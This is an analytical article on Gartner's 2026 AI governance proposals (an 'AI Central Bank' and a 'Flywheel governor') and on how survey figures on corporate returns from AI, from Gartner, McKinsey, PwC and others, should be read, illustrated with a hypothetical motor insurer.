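The diagram could help managers talk about restraints without treating every one as an obstacle, but the insurer can't use it to decide whether a particular restraint is worth having. The insurer needs the calculation for that, because the restriction on customer records is good drag if it costs £500,000 and possibly bad drag if it costs £3 million. Plummer says CIOs who outperform know how to introduce good drag and reduce bad drag, which is close to true by definition if "good" means whatever improves results.

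### The AI Central Bank and the Flywheel governor

In Orlando, Gartner advised companies to set up an AI Central Bank, which it defines as a "virtual control plane" for AI decisions across the enterprise. In a computer network, the control plane decides which route data should take, and other parts carry it. Plummer said the central bank "creates accountability, governs technology, manages economics, and creates shared intelligence". At the insurer, it might keep a list of every agent, set spending limits and make all departments calculate gains and losses the same way, while the claims department would still decide what to build.

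By the Barcelona conference, Gartner was recommending a Flywheel governor, named after the device that keeps an engine's speed steady. The governor would have more power than the central bank. In Gibson's November article, Plummer says it decides when value is worth the risk and whose view of value should dominate. If the insurer's claims department wanted to raise the agent's payment limit from £2,000 to £5,000 and the fraud team objected, the central bank would make sure that both used the same figures, and the governor would choose between them.

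Gartner also promised more for the second body in November than in October. In October, Plummer said the central bank would neither eliminate risk nor drive value, because only people can do that. In November, Moyer said that with a governor, value and risk flywheels "will always stay in alignment". Gibson's articles include no evidence for this, such as a company that has tried either body or a comparison of results before and after. The advice may still be reasonable, since somebody has to settle disagreements between departments.

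The nearest evidence is the survey that linked regular audits of AI systems to high value from generative AI. It covers only that practice, and Gartner warned in its announcement, as reported by APMdigest, that the benefit "depends on the specific governance practice". Some practices only reduce risk and help with legal compliance. A central body's daily work probably matters more than its name or its place in the organisation.

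Speed is another difficulty. Two weeks before Orlando, Gartner wrote that governance can't keep pace with autonomous systems if it depends on policies, committees and manual reviews. It advised companies to have engineers turn written policies into controls that software enforces. The insurer could build the £2,000 limit into its payment system, which would then reject any larger order from the agent within milliseconds. A governor that meets once a month couldn't stop a wrong payment in time, but it could set the limit and review the exceptions.

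### The case for taking more risk

Pogorelec reports that 64% of board members in a 2026 Gartner survey said organisations should take more technology risk to deliver shareholder value. One part of Gartner's advice in Orlando was similar. Tilo quotes Moyer urging companies to give creative employees who know AI, whom she calls "AI entrepreneurs", the freedom to reinvent work. Gartner's list of recommended actions in November no longer included this advice.

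The directors' and CIOs' views are compatible, because risk may be growing faster than value at a company that still takes far too little risk. The insurer with £5 million of value and £1 million of expected loss might have several more uses for AI that would each add £2 million of value and £500,000 of expected loss. Adopting them would make risk grow faster than value (the first would increase risk by 50% and value by 40%), but each would leave the company better off.

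A company can also lose money by not using AI. If rivals use AI to offer lower prices, an insurer without it might lose customers and, with them, £3 million a year in profit. An AI programme with a net loss of £1 million would then be the better choice, provided it kept those customers. Risk managers ranked this displacement fourth, and a company will miss it if it counts only the losses its own AI might cause.

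But the 64% figure reflects directors' opinions about what companies should do, and it doesn't show that companies that take more risk earn more. It also covers all technology, not just AI. If the question mentioned shareholder value, some directors may have agreed because that goal sounded attractive.

Shareholders also have reasons to accept risks that other people would not. An investor with shares in fifty insurers can absorb the loss if one fails, but that insurer's CIO, staff and customers can't spread their risk. In the example of the £200 million loss, the shareholders lose at most the company's £150 million of capital, so their expected loss is £1.5 million a year instead of £2 million. The remaining £50 million would fall on policyholders and other creditors. A board that considers only shareholder value would therefore accept somewhat more AI risk than is good for everyone affected,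 even if it estimated every probability correctly.

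## Do other surveys and studies also find that few companies gain much from AI?

Other surveys also find that large gains from AI are rare, though small ones are common. In 2026, 58% of department heads told Gartner they were seeing some positive value from AI. But in a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, only 37% of respondents said AI had added to their organisation's earnings, and about 6% met McKinsey's definition of a high performer. Studies that measure programmers' output show a similar pattern, with AI increasing the code they write far more than the number of products they release.

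### Gartner's other results from 2026

Gartner found that 13% of CIOs report significant or transformational value from AI. It published at least six other figures in 2026 on how well companies were doing with AI. These range from 3% to 58%, largely because they are based on different respondents and different definitions of success.

| Date | Respondents | What Gartner counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
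| January to April 2026 | 1,303 people at organisations with revenue of at least $50 million | AI successfully scaled across several business units, or an "AI-first" approach | 22% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | More than 1,000 heads of business functions | Some positive value from AI initiatives | 58% |
| April and May 2026 | 203 CEOs and senior business executives | Difficulty demonstrating financial returns from AI to stakeholders | 44% |
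| 2026 | Chief financial officers (number not given) | More than half of AI projects delivered measurable revenue growth or cost savings | 17% |
| Announced October 2026 | Not specified | Success of an AI use case | One in five |
| Announced October 2026 | Not specified | Desired cost savings through productivity alone | 3% |

The 22% measures how widely companies use AI, not how much they earn from it. The motor insurer might count as having scaled AI if it put assistants into claims, sales and customer service, even if it lost money on all three. It could also earn millions from a fraud detector in one department without being counted as having scaled AI.

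McKinsey asked a similar question, and 44% of respondents said that AI was scaling across their enterprise, twice Gartner's figure. The share was 54% among respondents at organisations with revenue of at least $1 billion. TechInformed points out that the two surveys use different populations and different definitions of scaling. McKinsey's respondents could say that AI was scaling when the process was only halfway done, whereas Gartner (2026) counted only organisations that had already succeeded.

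Gartner's definition of "success" in its one-in-five figure is less clear. According to TeamDay's summary of a Gartner keynote, in 2025 Gartner gave an AI initiative the same one-in-five odds of achieving a return on investment, and one-in-50 odds of "true transformation". If "success" still means a return on investment, the four in five that fail include useful projects that haven't yet earned back their cost. The insurer should treat those differently from projects that nobody uses.

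Two other results are in the same range. Gross reports that nearly three-quarters of senior business executives have successfully scaled fewer than 25% of their AI pilots. Gartner also found that 28% of AI projects in IT infrastructure meet expectations for return on investment (National Technology News, *Only 28% of AI infrastructure projects meet ROI expectations, Gartner says*). That figure would leave out a profitable project that returned less than its sponsor promised.

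### The origin of the 44% and the 3%

The 44% figure comes from Gartner's release, *Gartner Says 44% of CEOs Struggle to Demonstrate AI Financial Returns* (2026), and refers to CEOs who struggle to demonstrate "AI-driven financial returns to stakeholders". Gibson (2026), in *AI is key to growth, but CEOs struggle to demonstrate financial returns*, explains that the sample was small and included senior executives other than CEOs. With 203 respondents, the margin of error would be about seven points even for a random sample.

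A company may also have a return but struggle to demonstrate it. If the insurer's costs fall by £3 million in a year with a new AI agent and a mild winter, its chief executive may not be able to tell shareholders how much of the saving came from the agent. The other 56% didn't necessarily have good returns, since some may not have tried to demonstrate any. Respondents overall seem undeterred, since 75% plan to increase investment in technology.

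The 3% figure comes from Gartner's HR conference in Orlando, also in October, and is harder to trace. *Three actions HR must take to realise growth from AI* (Gibson, 2026) gives the closest account of Gartner's wording, reporting that 97% of organisations are "unable to achieve desired cost savings through productivity alone". The 3% is presumably the remaining organisations. The article cites a survey of 297 heads of HR and another of 1,865 employees for other figures, but gives no source for the 97%.

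News outlets then reported the 3% in at least four ways:

- Moore (2026), in *Gartner report finds just 3% of organizations say they've hit productivity*, describes organisations that have hit their productivity and savings goals.
- Blake (2026), in *Only 3% of Organizations Hit AI ROI Goals, Gartner Finds*, turns the savings target into a target for return on investment.
- TechSpot's *Gartner says only 3% of organizations are getting AI cost savings* (2026) refers to organisations "exceeding" their cost-saving targets.
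- The headline by Kelly (2026), in *‘Organizations will not generate cost savings from AI at this point’*, has 3% of companies recording any cost savings at all, although the summary below it restores the word "desired".

These versions would put the same company in different groups. Suppose the insurer wanted AI to save £2 million a year and it saved £1.5 million. The insurer is among the 97% by Gartner's wording but should be among the 3% by Kelly's headline. If it reached £2 million partly by ending a contract with an outside call centre, it might still not meet Gartner's definition, because the saving didn't come from productivity alone.

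The Gartner analyst CV Viverito went further than the figure allows by saying that "organisations will not generate cost savings from AI at this point". Some clearly do, since 17% of the chief financial officers in Gartner's own survey could point to measurable savings or extra revenue from most of their AI projects, as Pogorelec reports. It is safer to conclude that few companies save as much as they had hoped, and that this shortfall depends on their expectations as well as on AI.

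### How 3% and 58% can both be true

Suppose the insurer gives its claims assistant to all 400 handlers, hoping to cut the department's wage bill by £2 million. The assistant frees 10% of their time, equivalent to 40 full-time jobs. The head of claims uses most of that time to clear a backlog and leaves ten vacancies unfilled, saving £400,000 in wages, but the assistant costs more than that to run.

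The head of claims can truthfully report some positive value, because customers now wait days instead of weeks. The finance director can't find a net saving, the chief executive struggles to show shareholders a return, and the head of HR knows that the company missed its target. If Gartner surveyed all four about the same assistant, their answers could seem to contradict each other.

Martins blurs this difference by describing the 58% as having a positive return on investment. By that description, the insurer's head of claims would have reported a profit on a system that loses money.

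The results also differ in whether they count projects or companies. Imagine that every company runs four AI projects, each with a one-in-five chance of success that doesn't depend on the others. The chance that all four fail is

0.8⁴ ≈ 41%,

so 59% of companies have at least one success. Only about 3% have more than half of their projects succeed, meaning three or all four. It is a coincidence that these results are so close to Gartner's 58% and 3%, since Gartner asked about other things. But the same success rate can sound encouraging or dismal depending on whether the question is about any success or a majority of successes.

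In this example, the share of companies where most projects succeed is far below the 17% of finance chiefs who reported such a majority. The gap may arise partly because some companies have only one project, and a fifth of those companies would have a perfect record. The finance chiefs may also have used a looser definition of success than Gartner did for its one-in-five figure. Or successes may be concentrated in certain companies, where most projects work, while most projects elsewhere fail.

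An analysis by the accounting and consulting firm PwC supports the last explanation. PwC studied 1,217 organisations in 25 sectors and found that the top 20% captured 74% of the returns from AI, TechInformed reports. The average organisation in that group therefore gained about 11 times as much as the average one outside it (74/20 divided by 26/80). PwC measured returns by the revenue and efficiency gains that organisations reported, adjusted for what is typical in their sector, so optimistic respondents could have made the gap look bigger. Some concentration would also arise by luck, even if the reports were accurate.

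### Surveys by other firms

McKinsey's 2026 survey had 1,719 respondents in 97 countries. Its 37% figure refers to earnings before interest and taxes, roughly the profit from a company's operations. This is a stricter test than "some positive value", because the gain has to exceed the cost of the AI and be large enough to notice in the accounts. However, respondents judged for themselves whether AI had caused the gain.

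Blake adds that 80% of McKinsey's respondents reported personal productivity gains. So at least 43% of all respondents reported a personal gain but not a gain in their organisation's earnings.

According to TechSpot, a PwC survey of 4,454 CEOs, published in January 2026, found that 56% had seen neither lower costs nor higher revenue from AI. The other 44% saw a benefit or weren't sure, unlike the 44% in Gartner's CEO survey, who struggle to show one.

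Writer, which sells AI software to businesses, also ran a survey in 2026 with the research firm Workplace Intelligence. Blake reports that 29% of organisations saw a significant return from generative AI and 23% from AI agents. These low figures are more believable because Writer has a reason to prefer higher ones, although it could also use them to sell its product as the remedy.

| Survey or analysis | What it covered | Measure | Result |
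|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey, 2026 | 1,719 respondents in 97 countries | AI raised the organisation's operating earnings | 37% |
| McKinsey, 2026 | The same respondents | Met McKinsey's definition of a high performer | About 6% |
| PwC, January 2026 | 4,454 CEOs in 95 countries | No cost or revenue benefit from AI | 56% |
| Writer, 2026 | Organisations (number not given) | Significant return from generative AI | 29% |
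| Writer, 2026 | The same survey | Significant return from AI agents | 23% |

These surveys broadly agree with Gartner's, but they share some of its weaknesses. Like Gartner, McKinsey and PwC sell advice on AI, and people who answer long questionnaires about AI probably work at companies that are more interested in it than most. A national statistics office's survey of a random sample of all businesses would probably find less use of AI and fewer large gains, because the sample would include many small firms that have barely started using it.

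People also explain the success of McKinsey's high performers in a similar way to that of Gartner's vanguards. Blake reports that nearly three-quarters of the high performers had fundamentally redesigned their workflows, compared with roughly a quarter of other organisations. If the shares are 75% and 25%, and high performers are 6% of the total, then about 16% of organisations that redesigned their workflows are high performers (0.045 / 0.280), compared with 2% of the rest (0.015 / 0.720). This is a much stronger link than Gartner found for stopping rules, but about five in six organisations that redesigned their workflows still aren't high performers. As with stopping rules, organisations may also have succeeded first and made the change afterwards.

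### Counting projects instead of asking executives

The AI-Driven Enterprise (AIDE) Institute looked at nearly 17,000 individual AI projects at companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American listed companies. A financial result, such as cost savings or new revenue, was reported for 3% of them, according to *Why HR may be the bottleneck and the fix* (Stoller, 2026). The match with Gartner's 3% is another coincidence, since Gartner's figure is a share of organisations and concerns a savings target.

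An AI project may have results that the company never reported. The company might announce the project when it starts and never publish the savings, because it didn't measure them or didn't want competitors to know. But companies that do publish results have a reason to choose flattering ones. So the AIDE figure is good evidence that companies rarely show what they gain from AI, and weaker evidence of how often they gain.

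The share was slightly lower, at about 2.5%, among the 479 projects that name the AI company Anthropic or its model Claude. That is only 12 projects, too few to draw conclusions about Anthropic from the difference.

One of the successes shows why such gains rarely appear in a company's earnings. The pizza chain Domino's now spends $20 to $30 a week on agents that track competitors' prices, down from thousands of dollars a month for outside consultants, according to Brainbase Labs, which runs the agents. Even a saving of $5,000 a month would be only $60,000 a year, too little to notice in the accounts of a company with billions in sales. Domino's could therefore truthfully report that the project was very successful and that it had no visible effect on earnings.

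The best-known figure from 2025 has the same problem. TechSpot describes an MIT report from that year as finding that 95% of AI implementations don't increase profits. People often cite this as the failure rate of generative AI pilots, but a pilot can succeed without adding much to profits. The insurer's trial with 20 handlers could save 6 minutes on every claim, far more than it needs to pay for itself, and still add only about £50,000 to profits over its three months. The 95% figure is also too old to describe the agents that companies were deploying in late 2026.

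### What happens to the time that AI saves

Employees report gains more often than executives do. In a July 2025 survey of 2,986 employees, Gartner (2025) found that 62% said AI had saved them time, and those in roles suited to AI saved an average of 1.5 hours a day. Another 7% said they had lost time because of it.

An hour and a half is about a fifth of a working day, but few companies see it in their earnings because a company pays its staff the same when they finish early. To turn the time into money, it has to employ fewer people, sell more, or do something customers will pay extra for.

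Gartner's 2026 survey of 1,865 employees found that only 21% of the time freed by AI went into more innovative work. If that share applied to the 1.5 hours, about 19 minutes a day would go into such work. Gibson quotes Viverito as saying that companies have no trouble creating spare capacity but struggle to redirect it to something valuable. The other 79% may still be useful. A claims handler who uses the spare time to settle more claims is doing ordinary work, but that may be what the insurer needs.

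Companies with good returns from AI don't seem more likely to have cut staff, even though cutting staff is the most direct way to turn saved time into money. Gartner surveyed organisations that were piloting or deploying "autonomous business capabilities", broadly systems that run part of a business with little human direction. About 80% had reduced their workforce, and the share was nearly the same among those with higher returns as among those with modest or negative ones, according to Digital Terminal's *Gartner Highlights Disconnect Between AI Savings and Business Value*.

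Gartner (2026) concluded in the title of its release that such layoffs "do not deliver returns", which is too strong. The comparison only covers whether companies cut jobs, but the size of the cuts could matter more. A company that removed 2% of its staff and one that removed 20% would both be in the 80%. Companies in trouble may also cut jobs for reasons unrelated to AI, which would hide any benefit from the cuts at healthier ones.

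### Measured output in software development

Programming is a good test of these opinions because it is one of the most common uses of AI and programmers' tools record what they produce. In Gartner's survey of 1,303 respondents, automated code generation was the only use to rank in the top three IT uses for both popularity (44% pursued it) and positive returns (23%). About half of those who pursued it had a positive return if both figures are shares of all respondents, but 23% did if the second figure covers only those who pursued it.

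*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests per developer doubled. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague usually checks before it is added. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, which suggests that they didn't meet the target by submitting obviously broken code.

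This is stronger evidence than an executive's impression, but pull requests vary in size, and developers told to double their output might split one large change into two small ones. With a constant share of reversals, doubling the number of changes also doubles the number of failures to find and repair, for example from 2 in 100 changes to 4 in 200. The study also doesn't show whether the firm's customers got twice as much useful software.

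Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). At the top of that range, programmers do more than twice as much coding per release.

A bottleneck could explain a gap of this size. Before a company can release a program, people have to decide what it should do, review the code, test it and fix what breaks. If coding takes up a share *s* of the total work and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast, the number of releases rises by a factor of

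1 / (1 − *s* + *s*/2.8).

This equals 1.3 if coding is about 36% of the work. Even an AI that wrote all the code instantly would then raise releases by only 56%, because the other 64% of the work would take as long as before. The calculation is only an illustration, because 180% is the top of a range and the extra code may have gone into bigger releases instead of more of them.

The bottleneck would also shift if AI took over reviewing and testing, as it increasingly can. The 30% therefore mostly shows how much software companies gain from speeding up one step while the others stay the same, not the most they could gain from AI.

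The downloads are harder to explain by a bottleneck inside the company. People have limited time to try new software, so 30% more releases may mostly compete for the same users. The same could happen in other businesses. If every insurer settles claims faster, customers are better off but no insurer gains many new ones, and surveys of company profits would not measure the customers' benefit.

### Did the gap narrow between 2025 and 2026?

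The gap between AI's benefits for individual workers and its benefits for company earnings probably didn't narrow much. TechInformed reports that 37% of McKinsey's respondents saw higher earnings, little changed from a year earlier. The success rate Gartner reports for AI use cases also stayed at one in five.

The share of organisations with large gains also looks flat, although this comparison is rougher. In October 2025, Gartner (2025) reported that 88% of HR leaders said their organisations had not realised significant business value from AI tools, so at most 12% had. The figure for CIOs in 2026 was 13%. HR leaders and CIOs see different parts of a company, so the one-point difference can't establish whether there was progress.

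Gains from AI can grow even when these percentages stay flat. Gibson reports that AI use cases have accelerated over the past two years. If the insurer had ten projects in 2025 and twenty in 2026, a constant success rate of one in five would mean four successes instead of two. McKinsey's 37% includes any company whose earnings rose, whether by 0.1% or 10%, so the average gain could have doubled without changing that figure.

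Small changes in the share itself would also be hard to detect. With random samples of about 1,700 respondents each year, a rise of less than three points could easily be due to chance.

The surveys also lag behind the technology. The people Gartner surveyed between January and April 2026 were probably judging systems their companies had chosen in 2025 or earlier, and only 37% of the CIOs surveyed that summer had deployed AI agents. Results from agents deployed in late 2026 will mostly appear in 2027 surveys.
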